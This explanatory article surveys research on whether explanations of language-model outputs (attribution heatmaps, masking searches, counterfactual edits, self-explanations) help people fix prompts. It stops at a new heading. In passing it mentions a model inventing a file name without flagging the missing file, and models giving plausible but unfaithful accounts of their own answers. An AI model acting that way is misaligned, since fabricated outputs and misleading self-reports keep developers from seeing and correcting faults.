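# Whether explanations of language-model outputs help people correct models and write prompts with less trial and error

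## Why prompts are fixed by guesswork and what an explanation could add

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing: the developer's standing instructions, any worked examples, and the user's request. The output is the text the model writes in response. When an output is wrong, badly formatted or off the point, most people change the prompt and try again, because rewriting a few sentences is far easier than retraining a model.

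Fixing prompts by trial and error works to some extent, but it involves a lot of guessing. An explanation of an output is a claim about what caused the model to produce it, so it might reduce the guessing. People who work with models disagree about whether it does. Some build tools that point to the part of the prompt responsible for an output. Many users ask the model why it answered as it did. Others doubt that explanations are worth reading and prefer to run a batch of tests and keep the prompt that scores best. The same disagreement extends to multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents exchange messages and use tools to do one task.

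An explanation in this sense differs from an argument that the output is correct. A model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached in a different way, and that argument will not help someone trying to change the answer.

### How a prompt becomes an output

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so an early difference between two runs of the same prompt can lead to very different outputs.

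Output can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The output varied because a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Software that keeps the order constant gave 1,000 identical completions, but only whoever runs the server can install it.

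Some current models don't let users change the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), which gives access to many companies' models, lists the setting as ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that one model accepts only the default value of 1.

Differences between a model's outputs do not always matter. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) got between 6 and 11 distinct programs per experiment from Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0, and all of them were correct. They differed in details such as variable names and comments. A person correcting a prompt needs to know the behaviour rate, which is the share of repeated samples from one prompt that show a given behaviour. If a fault has a rate of 50%, a single clean run after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit worked, because the old prompt would also have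 produced a clean run half the time.

### Why a small rewording can change behaviour

Sometimes a phrase that looks incidental controls the result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated pipeline that looks for odd outputs, edits the prompt, and samples again to see whether the oddity goes away. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" in its place, the story stayed a comedy.

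*Read and Ignore* (2026) measured a similar swing in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model working as an agent. Under the original prompt, the model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs of one scenario. One rewording lowered that to 0% and another raised it to 100%. Each version had only ten runs, but a change from none to all is hard to attribute to chance. The model's broader habits, such as rereading files and rarely writing any, persisted under every rewording.

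Other behaviour hardly budges. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision problems with careful paraphrases of them on four models and detected no statistically reliable shift. Those paraphrases preserved every fact and the order of the options, so the result covers a gentle kind of rewording. And wording effects, where they exist, are more than sampling noise. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models for a ranked list of 20 genes using two closely matched prompts. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even when each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. (The prompts did differ slightly in emphasis, so some of the gap may be legitimate.)

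Why should two prompts with one meaning give different outputs? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Inside the model each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. For two prompts whose hidden states lie close together, the gap in the log probability of the next token obeys, approximately,

gap in log probability ≤ steepness × distance

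where steepness is how sharply the log probability responds to changes in the hidden state, and distance is how far apart the two states are. A model that pulled prompts with the same meaning together would shrink the distance and so force the gap towards zero. Liu and Chu found the reverse. In Llama-3.2-3B the distance grew from near 0 to about 70 over the model's layers. A loose upper limit only permits a large gap and doesn't produce one, so they also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. Their models were all small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and it's unclear how much carries over to the largest ones.

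The best prompt may also look strange even when the predictor is perfect. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied predictors of coin flips, for which they could search every possible prompt. Suppose a predictor is trained on sequences from two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The prompt is a run of flips, and the goal is to make the predictor continue like the 70% coin. The natural prompt has 7 heads in 10 flips. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Seven heads and three tails give odds of about 339 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. The best prompt is therefore all heads, even though the desired output is only 70% heads. Working this out requires knowing which coins were in the training data, and users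 of commercial models have no such knowledge. Coin flips are far simpler than language, as Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows how intuition about wording can fail even when the model has no defect.

### The four steps of correction

To correct a prompt, someone has to notice the fault, find its cause, edit the prompt, and check the edit. Another case from Karvonen and colleagues shows that a person can notice the fault without finding its cause. A model invented a file name when calling a tool, because a formatting rule in the prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model flagged the missing file, so the rule had apparently left it no way to report the problem. Someone who noticed only the invented name might well add a line forbidding invented file names and leave the formatting rule in place.

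An explanation can help most with finding the cause of a fault. If exactly one sentence in a 12-sentence prompt causes the fault, someone who deletes sentences one at a time in random order will need 6.5 trials on average to find it. An explanation that identifies the right sentence reduces this to one trial, while one that identifies the wrong sentence adds a wasted trial. Real prompts are messier, since two sentences can jointly cause a fault, but the same tradeoff applies. An explanation is worth using if it is right often enough to justify the effort of getting it and of following it when it's wrong.

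Knowing the cause makes the edit easier, though not automatic. The formatting rule was presumably there for a reason, perhaps because other software reads the output, so the developer still has to find wording that keeps the format and lets the model report a problem.

Explanations help less with the first step, noticing a fault, and the last, checking the fix. To notice a fault, a person has to know what a good output looks like, and an argument about whether the output is correct helps more with that than an account of what caused it. Checking a fix means sampling again. If a fault appears in 10% of outputs, ten runs in a row will be clean about 35% of the time (0.9^10) even when nothing has been fixed. An explanation can't change those odds, and can only reduce the number of edits that need checking.

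### How people correct prompts now

In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of professional practice. They interviewed 16 developers whose programs contain prompts, watched 8 developers change prompts in their own projects, and surveyed 50, including those 8. Trying fixes was the most common activity, and 81% did it often or always. Of those who rated the question, 88% said they frequently ask which part of the prompt might have caused the behaviour, and 85% said a tool that answered it would be very or extremely helpful. One interviewee called finding the places that needed fixing "the big challenge".

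Asking the model is much less common. Only 29% of those who rated the question said they frequently look at the model's stated reason, while 73% said help with this would be valuable. The 73% overstates general interest, because only people who had already rated the general activity as frequent or helpful saw the detailed questions. Among all respondents, 24% often debug through model explanations and 41% would find help with it very useful, compared with 63% and 68% for debugging by reading the prompt.

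In the sessions and interviews, developers got models to explain themselves in a few ways. One, who was building a classifier for financial text, instructed the model in the prompt to explain each decision. Another, whose agent played a video game, read the agent's recorded reasoning in a monitoring tool. Searching the prompt's wording would not have found all of that agent's faults, because some came from program code that fed it hidden levels of the game.

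Liang and colleagues then reviewed 72 research and commercial tools and found 28 that repair or optimise prompts, 4 that present a model's explanations, and only 2 that help locate the part of a prompt responsible for the model's behaviour. None of the tools could show which part of a change between two versions had altered the behaviour, although 86% of the people who rated that question wanted help with it.

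Casual users have less information to work from. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in the Edge browser's sidebar to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Nearly all had a prompting strategy, but the strategies contradicted one another. Some wrote as much detail as possible because they believed it would bring a detailed answer. Others split the task into short prompts because they believed long ones make the assistant miss details. The students had picked up these ideas by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and none mentioned Microsoft's guidance.

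When Copilot failed to return what they wanted, the students often blamed themselves for not having written a better prompt. Many also believed that asking the same question later would produce the same answer if the sources hadn't changed. These beliefs help explain how bad advice survives. Because responses are sampled, a person who rewords a prompt may get a better one by chance and credit the rewording. None of the 20 students asked Copilot how it had produced a response. They were a small group doing low-stakes tasks, so this doesn't show that ordinary users have no interest in explanations, but asking for one evidently wasn't automatic.

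Guesswork can still work well. MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article on research by the school's affiliates, describes an experiment in which nearly 1,900 people tried to recreate a picture by typing instructions to an image generator. About half of the improvement from a newer generator came from how people adapted their prompts to it. They had no explanations, only the target picture and the result of each attempt. An explanation has to be more helpful than that kind of feedback, which is immediate and easy to get when the goal is visible, though often it isn't.

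### Kinds of explanation

A prompt from Karvonen and colleagues illustrates the main kinds. A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which takes a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

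Input attribution scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute these scores. Some methods delete or mask a word and record how the output's probability changes. Others use the slope of that probability with respect to the model's internal representation of each word. For the script, a good attribution would presumably give high scores to the names "max" and "min", but the reader would still have to work out what those words did. Scores for single words can also miss effects that depend on two words together, so some methods score pairs.

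A counterfactual edit changes the prompt to test whether the behaviour changes. Here the pipeline renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b and left the arithmetic alone. The wrong range appeared in 26 of 30 samples before the renaming and in 1 of 30 after it. In further edits, the names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Such edits give direct evidence about causes, but someone has to think of the right edit first.

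A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it answered as it did. The model may give it before the answer, as a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning it writes out), or afterwards, in reply to a question. Asked about the script, a model might write that it took the names as the limits of the range and skipped the arithmetic, which would fit the experiments. It might equally argue for its wrong answer instead of explaining it, by writing that the function picks a number between min and max, so 10 and 2 must give 2 to 9.

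Activation reading turns a model's activations, the numerical states it computes as it processes each token, into words or labelled features. Karvonen and colleagues describe three types of activation reader. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a set of features, each with a short description. A natural-language autoencoder produces a free-form description of the activation. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. At the word "max", any of these readers might report something about the upper end of a range, but the user would still have to infer that the idea's presence there led to the mistake. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

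### What makes an explanation good

Sun distinguishes three qualities of explanations that people conflate in everyday talk. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to a reader. Utility is whether it helps the reader achieve their goal.

The script example shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. "The script was long and I lost track" is plausible, and people often say such things about themselves. But it explains this error poorly, because renaming two parameters nearly eliminated it while the script stayed the same length. A complete printout of the model's activations would be entirely faithful but useless to someone fixing a prompt. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it makes the reader confident in the wrong edit.

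In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) take seriously the possibility that an unfaithful explanation, one that misdescribes the model's computation, might still lead people to expect the right behaviour on similar inputs. That could be enough for correcting prompts. Karvonen and colleagues likewise treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour, which experiments can test, and make no claim about the model's internal mechanism.

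Nobody can look up the true cause of an output, but an explanation can still be graded by how well it lets an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs. This measure is called counterfactual simulatability. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers yes to "do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, whether or not starfish swim.

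*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which introduced the measure for language models' explanations, scored them on generality and precision. Generality is how far an explanation applies beyond the original input, and precision is how well the guesses readers make from it match the model's real outputs. Both matter because an explanation can score well on precision by covering almost nothing.

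Neither score shows what the reader could have guessed unaided. Hong and Roth therefore have each observer predict twice. In the first phase the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. In the second phase the observer also sees the explanation. The instructions ask for the answer the model will give, which may differ from the right one. The score is then

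simulatability = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

Suppose a reader must predict, for 20 edited versions of the animation script, whether Gemma will misstate the range. Without an explanation, the reader gets 12 right, or 60%. With an explanation that the error comes from parameter names that suggest a range, the reader gets 17 right, or 85%, so the explanation scores +25 percentage points. If the explanation had instead attributed the error to the script's length, the reader might have expected no error in any shortened version and got only 9 right, for a score of −15 points. The possible gain depends on how accurate the reader is to begin with, since someone who already predicts 95% of cases correctly can improve by at most 5 points.

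Because outputs vary from run to run, a "change in behaviour" also needs a definition. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by no more than 15. The renaming in the script moved the rate by 83 points. They point out that predicting such results has no practical value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can run the edit. The score can, however, identify explanations that help people see which edits are worth running.

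## The case for finding which part of the prompt caused the output

Supporters of input attribution want a program to find the words that caused a fault, so that people don't have to search for them by rewording the prompt. A developer who knows which words to change can focus every later attempt on them and leave the rest of the prompt as it is. Gemma misread the animation script because of two parameter names, and anyone who knew that could have renamed them straight away.

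*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) scored input tokens by how much they contributed to a model's errors on realistic benchmarks. Masking the top-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token. The paper recommends that developers use a heatmap of the scores to decide which segments of a prompt to rewrite. If two tokens cause a typical error, most of the rewording people do now changes words that make no difference.

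Supporters can also point to the quality of the evidence. Removing part of a prompt and running the model again is an experiment, while reading the prompt and judging which part ought to matter is a guess. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) treats such experiments as the ground truth. It divides a prompt into three components, removes one at a time, samples five answers and counts how many change. In one example, a user asks how many hours a girl and her mother will need for a 360-piece puzzle, gives their speeds, and asks for a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model answered 1, which is correct, in all five samples. When the researchers removed the puzzle's size and the speeds, it still answered 1 in four samples out of five. Most readers would have picked those numbers as the cause of the answer. (Perhaps 1 was an easy guess, or the model had met the puzzle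 in training.)

### A classifier whose users could edit the weights

The idea is older than today's language models. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, described a system that explains each prediction to its user, who then corrects the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together one probability for each word in a message. For a given topic,

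probability of a word = (virtual count + actual count of the word) ÷ (virtual + actual counts of all words)

The actual count is how often the word appears in that topic's training messages. The virtual count is usually 1, so that a word missing from those messages doesn't make the product zero. EluciDebug drew each word's probability as a bar, and users changed the virtual count by dragging the bar.

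Suppose "goal" appears 8 times in the hockey messages and 2 times in the baseball messages, and both sets have the same total word count. Adding a virtual count of 1 to each gives a ratio of 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, in favour of hockey. The user can change the prediction with the same bars that explain it. Dragging the hockey bar up until its virtual count is 7 raises the ratio to 15 to 3, or 5 to 1, ignoring the small change in the total.

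Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience, who had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty had the explanations and the bars, and the other 37 could only label messages as hockey or baseball. The group with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Its classifiers also did better, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) Each action by the group with explanations improved F1 by 0.34% on average, about twice the labelling group's 0.16%.

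The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt everyone's classifier offline with every word from the labelled messages. The prototype had started with only ten words, which users with the bars could extend. With all those words included, the labelling group scored 0.94 against 0.87, but its members had labelled 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the other group. Labelling never did better for the same number of actions. Explanations saved attempts, but users could still get a better classifier by labelling many more messages.

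A language model has no equivalent of those bars, so a developer can't directly set how much "max" counts. Naive Bayes can represent a word's effect with one number because the word contributes the same factor wherever it appears. In a language model, the effect depends on the surrounding words, and the parameters that produce it also process every other word. A developer who learns that "max" caused an error can only change the text and run the model again, and the new text may have side effects.

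### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool from Google that shades each part of a prompt according to its influence on the output. The user selects part of the output, such as a sentence, and the tool feeds it to the model together with the prompt. The tool then computes a gradient for each earlier token, which measures how fast the model's score for the selected text changes as the numbers representing that token change. One version of the salience score is the size of the gradient, and another multiplies the gradient by the token's numbers. Either version takes a single pass through the model, so the shading appears quickly enough for interactive work.

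Scores for single tokens are hard to read in a prompt of several pages, so Sequence Salience adds them up for each word, sentence or paragraph. A long sentence can therefore get a high score just because it contains many tokens. Tenney and colleagues did not find this to be a major problem when they used the tool themselves.

In one illustration, a developer has a prompt that recommends restaurant dishes and includes three worked examples. Given a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, the model describes quiche Lorraine as a tart with cheese and eggs but says it's worth trying. The developer selects this recommendation, and a tool for tracing outputs to parts of the prompt heavily shades a line in the second worked example. That line notes that onion soup contains onions, which the customer in the example dislikes, yet the next line recommends the soup. The developer recognises a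 copy-paste error, corrects it and runs the prompt again.

The tool shaded the line above the mistake, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. Careful proofreading would have worked as well in a prompt with three short examples, but with fifty the tool might save a good deal of reading, because it narrows down where to look.

In a second illustration, the model sets up an arithmetic problem correctly but gets the calculation wrong. The heatmap's shading is spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt, so the developer suspects that some calculation notes in the worked examples are distracting the model, and deletes them. The shading then concentrates on the numbers the model needs to combine, so someone looking only at the heatmap would think the edit had worked, but the answer is still wrong. The developer concludes that this model is bad at arithmetic and may need a calculator.

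Tenney and colleagues concede that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior". A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word, so it is a poor guide to the effect of replacing the word, which is a large change. Gradients also require access to the model's internals, so users of a closed commercial model would have to compute them on an open substitute and hope that the two models behave alike.

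### Words that act together

Deleting words one at a time avoids the problem with slopes because it measures the effect of a real edit, but it can miss words that overlap in meaning. Chang, Cao and colleagues show this in *XPROMPT* (2024), and again in *JoPA* (2025), which uses their method's present name, with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is deleted, the model can infer it from the other. Both words therefore get low scores, and single-word deletion rates "his" as the most important word in the prompt.

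JoPA, short for joint prompt attribution, looks for the group of tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original output. Trying every group is impractical, since a prompt of 100 tokens contains 161,700 groups of three. Instead, the program computes the gradient once and masks the few tokens with the largest values. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token with an unmasked one, favouring those with large gradients, and keeps each swap that lowers the probability further. The search took about 15 seconds per prompt on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, while Captum, a program that removes tokens one at a time, took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds.

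On a set of news articles, masking three tokens chosen by JoPA cut the probability of the original output to 60% of its former value on average. Masking three tokens chosen by Captum left it at 91%, and masking three random ones left it at 94%. This test favours JoPA, because JoPA's search minimises the same probability that the test measures. Chang and colleagues also had the model write a new output from each masked prompt and measured how similar it was in meaning to the original. JoPA's lead was narrower on this measure, with a similarity of 0.84 after masking its tokens, compared with 0.90 for Captum's and 0.92 for random ones.

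The larger problem for someone correcting a prompt is that JoPA explains the whole output. A user who dislikes the story's gloomy ending learns that "doctor" and "patient" shaped the story, which was already obvious. The search could in principle target only the faulty passage, which would suit correction better, but it would still need the model's gradients and output probabilities.

### Replacing words instead of hiding them

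*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) presents CELL, a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. CELL looks for a slightly altered prompt that gets a clearly different reply, then shows the user both prompts and their replies for comparison. In one example, a model gave an uninformative reply when asked about the worst part of its job, but an informative one when "worst" was replaced with "most important". This suggests that "worst" had triggered the model's safety training.

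CELL splits the prompt into pieces of one to three words, masks a piece, and has a second, smaller language model fill the gap with something plausible. It sends the altered prompt to the main model and scores how much the new reply differs from the original. The user supplies the scoring function, which could measure how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one. A simple version of the search tries every piece, keeps the highest-scoring replacement, and repeats the process on the remaining pieces, but this takes too many model calls on a long document. The full version limits the number of calls in advance. It starts with many altered prompts, drops the lower-scoring half in each round, and spends more calls on variations of those that remain.

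With contradiction as the score, CELL found a contrast for 58% to 71% of prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for 66% to 79% on a 70-billion-parameter one, depending on the size of the pieces. In a comparison with simply telling a language model to edit the prompt so that the reply would change, CELL's altered prompts produced contradictory replies 75% to 85% of the time, while the language model's edits did so 12% to 15% of the time.

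The altered prompts differed from the originals by 16% to 32% of their words, or about three to six changes in a 20-word prompt. The search never tests which of those changes were necessary. It also runs each altered prompt only once, so a difference between replies may be partly due to chance. In the tests that scored how helpful a reply was, CELL searched for edits that made the reply worse. Such edits are of limited use to someone who already has a bad reply, although the scoring function could be reversed to find edits that improve it.

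Luss and colleagues had a language model judge the explanations instead of people, partly because a human test would involve predicting replies, and "humans cannot predict an LLM response". If that were always true, no explanation could pass a test of counterfactual simulatability.

### Masking words and counting outputs

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) account for chance by using a behaviour's average score. They define an explanation as a minimal set of prompt elements whose removal makes that score cross a threshold. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. The elements can be words, sentences or whole documents, and the behaviour can be anything that a classifier can detect in the output.

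1. Sample. Run the original prompt 10 times.
2. Score. Have a classifier rate each output, and combine the ratings into one number, such as the share of outputs that it labels as toxic. If the number is already below the threshold, stop, because the prompt has no fault to explain.
3. Mask each element. Replace the first word with underscores, run the prompt another 10 times and score the outputs. Restore the word and do the same with the second, and so on to the end.
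4. Rank. Sort the words by the score that remained when each was hidden. Any word that brought the score below the threshold on its own is an explanation.
5. Search for minimal sets. Take the words that were not enough alone and try them in pairs, then in threes, starting with those that lowered the score most. Whenever a set succeeds, discard all larger sets that contain it. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

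The first of three case studies used news headlines as prompts. Two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, wrote an article for each headline, and a classifier labelled the article left, centre or right. Goethals and colleagues note that their choice to study right-leaning output was arbitrary. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model produced right-leaning articles in 8 out of 10 runs. Hiding "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3, as did hiding "after" and "accusation" together. For OLMo, hiding any one of "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced the count to 0, and hiding either "challenges" or "to" alone reduced it to 1.

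The second case study looked for toxic output, which is rare, so it used 100 samples per test and a threshold of 5 in 100. The fragment "That it's led by a 'band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with Llama and 3 with OLMo. An explanation of one model's behaviour may not apply to another model given the same prompt. The third case study hid whole sentences in long story prompts to find the ones that made the stories negative. These explanations averaged just over two sentences, compared with barely more than one word for headlines and toxic text.

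### The cost of the search

Testing each word of a 20-word prompt takes 210 generations: 10 for the original prompt and 10 with each word masked. If no single word is sufficient, testing all 190 pairs takes another 1,900 generations, and testing all 1,140 groups of three takes 11,400 more. With 100 samples instead of 10, as in the toxicity study, testing the single words takes 2,100 generations.

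Much of this is trial and error done by a machine. It may still be worthwhile, since the program can run its trials in parallel while the developer does something else, and people's time usually costs more than computing. But the number of generations grows with the length of the prompt, and the standing instructions of a commercial product can be thousands of words long. Goethals and colleagues suggest testing large units first and then searching inside the ones that matter. For a prompt of 30 sentences with 20 words each, testing every word takes 6,010 generations. Testing the sentences first takes 310, and testing the words of the one sentence that caused the fault takes 200 more. The saving depends on a single sentence causing the fault, and the first stage could miss two sentences that cause it jointly.

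*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) presents MExGen, a method for long inputs that scores parts of a document by altering them and measuring the effect on a summary or an answer. In automated and human evaluations, its explanations were more faithful than the available alternatives, including models' explanations of their own outputs.

With only ten samples, chance can also make a harmless word look like an explanation. The headline study counted a score of 5 out of 10 as low enough for the hidden word to qualify. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time and hiding a word makes no difference, ten runs will still give 5 or fewer such articles about 37% of the time. In a headline of 20 harmless words, about seven would therefore pass as explanations. With 40 samples and the same cut-off of one half, the false alarm rate falls to about 13%, but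 the test requires 840 generations. False alarms are rarer when the fault is more frequent. If the original rate is 90%, a harmless word passes about once in 600 tests of ten samples each.

Chance can't explain why hiding "to" in the RFK headline cut OLMo's count from 8 to 1. Even if the true rate had been 60%, a harmless edit would give a result that low only about twice in a thousand tries. The blank itself may be responsible, because a headline with a gap looks like a quiz question or a damaged document, and a small model may continue it as something other than a partisan news story. Another result is consistent with this. For the headline "Tesla to lay off more than 10% of workforce, report says", 8 of OLMo's 10 articles leaned right, and hiding any one of "to", "off", "more" or "workforce" cut the count to 0.

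If hiding almost any word removes the fault, the explanation for each word is correct by the study's definition but doesn't help an editor decide what to change. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with a special masking token instead of underscores, but the token also leaves a visible gap. Deleting words, or adding a blank without hiding anything, would separate the effect of removing a word from the effect of leaving a gap.

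### What edits based on the explanations achieved

Goethals and colleagues then tested whether their explanations pointed to useful edits, which few papers on attribution do. They took the 20 words from the headline study that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in headlines. They then searched 21,382 headlines they had not yet analysed and picked the 100 that contained the most of these words. OLMo's articles for those headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. The words therefore predicted behaviour on new prompts, although some of them, such as "Netanyahu", may simply mark topics on which the model leans right.

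The next test kept the topic fixed and changed the wording. ChatGPT supplied synonyms for the 20 words, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", which left the headlines' meaning roughly the same. With these synonyms, right-leaning output on the 100 headlines fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. Regression to the mean can't explain the drop, because the researchers selected the headlines by their wording, not by the articles they produced.

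The test lacks a comparison set of headlines in which ChatGPT replaced the same number of other words, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from choosing the right words and how much from having ChatGPT rewrite part of a headline. The rate after the edits was even lower than the 38.3% for random headlines. Goethals and colleagues treat this as evidence for the method, but it could also mean that the synonyms had their own effect, since "Israeli prime minister" is more formal than "Netanyahu" and may suggest a more neutral newspaper.

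The story study did include such a control. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. The score fell to 0.28 when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the sentences that the explanations had identified, and to 0.31 when it paraphrased the same number of random sentences. Random paraphrasing therefore achieved 0.08 of the 0.11 improvement, or nearly three quarters. Goethals and colleagues suggest that this is because chat models tend towards a positive tone and make whatever they rephrase more positive. If the headline result divided in the same proportion, about 13 of its 18 percentage points would come from rewriting alone and about 5 from knowing which words to rewrite. The true split could be quite different, and measuring it would require the control that the headline experiment lacked.

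The gap of 0.03 probably understates the value of the explanations somewhat, because the explanations had also identified 31.6% of the random sentences. If paraphrasing an identified sentence has the same average effect in both groups, the figures imply a drop of about 0.07 for the other sentences, so the real gap would be nearer 0.04 or 0.05. That is still small compared with the standard deviations of the scores, which were 0.34 and 0.37, and Goethals and colleagues report no significance test for the gap.

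In the toxicity experiment, the goal was to provoke toxic outputs instead of removing them. GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts around five random words from the explanations, and 3.0% of the resulting outputs were toxic. The rate was 2.3% for prompts built around five random words from the worst original prompts, and 0.6% for the dataset as a whole. Most of the increase came from knowing which prompts were bad, and knowing which words were responsible added 0.7 percentage points.

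All of these follow-up tests ran on OLMo, a model with 1 billion parameters. A single phrase can also affect larger models, as "max" and "min" did with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but it is unknown how often particular words cause their faults. Other language models wrote the synonyms and paraphrases, and no people took part, so the tests can't show whether reading an explanation helps someone find a good edit sooner. In a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues, 77 people corrected a classifier, but the papers on Sequence Salience, JoPA, CELL and prompt-counterfactual explanations include no comparable experiment in which people correct a prompt.

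### From a guilty word to a better prompt

Even a perfect attribution doesn't tell a user how to fix the prompt. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an old and small model, and most of the stories were negative. Their algorithm correctly identifies "horrible" as the cause. But a user who wrote "horrible" presumably wanted a horrible story, and deleting the word abandons that request. The researchers separate the question of what in a prompt caused an output from the question of what to do about it. Deleting the word raised the average sentiment above zero, which was the threshold, but a good number of stories were still negative. A developer who needs negative stories to be rare would have to set a different threshold, and might then get a different explanation or none.

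Attribution also has trouble with errors caused by something missing from the prompt. If a prompt never mentions that the customer is a child, no word in it is responsible for the unsuitable answer, and a heatmap will shade whatever else influenced the text. Sequence Salience partly addresses this by letting the user type in the output they wanted and shading the words that would favour it, which may show that an instruction is present but weak. CELL can in principle find a missing phrase by chance, because its infilling model sometimes writes more words than it removes. Neither tool can reliably supply a requirement that the developer has in mind but hasn't written down.

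Sometimes the cause lies in the model rather than the prompt. All 10 articles Llama wrote for "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel" leaned right, and the algorithm found no explanation. Goethals and colleagues argue that such a failure suggests that the behaviour is the model's default and that rewording the prompt won't help. A developer who believed this could change models instead of trying many more edits. However, the search stops after 60 seconds, so an empty result may only mean that it ran out of time before reaching the right combination.

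Developers also have to correct standing instructions that serve thousands of different requests, and the words that caused one bad output may improve the outputs for other requests. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) scores each segment of a prompt across a batch of failures. Its program masks a segment, measures how the error changes on the examples that the prompt got wrong, averages the result and blends it with the segment's score from earlier rounds. It then selects the four segments with the highest scores for editing. Averaging reduces the effect of a chance result on any one example, but the program needs examples with known right answers, and a developer who has those can also score whole prompts against them without any attribution.

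## The case for asking the model why it answered as it did

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. A developer sends one more message and gets a reply in ordinary language, whereas testing each word of a 20-word prompt takes 210 generations. Asking works on closed commercial models because it needs no gradients or output probabilities. A reply can also identify something missing from the prompt, which a heatmap can't show.

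People who favour asking claim that the model's reply contains enough information to be worth reading, but usually not that it describes the model's computation accurately. In the earlier example of a 12-sentence prompt with one faulty sentence, random deletion took 6.5 trials on average. If the developer first tries deleting the sentence the model names, then goes back to random deletion, the average falls to 4 when the model is right half the time, and to 6 when it is right one time in six. These figures assume that the developer gives up on a wrong explanation after one failed trial, which may be less likely when the explanation is convincing.

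### Explanation as a conversation

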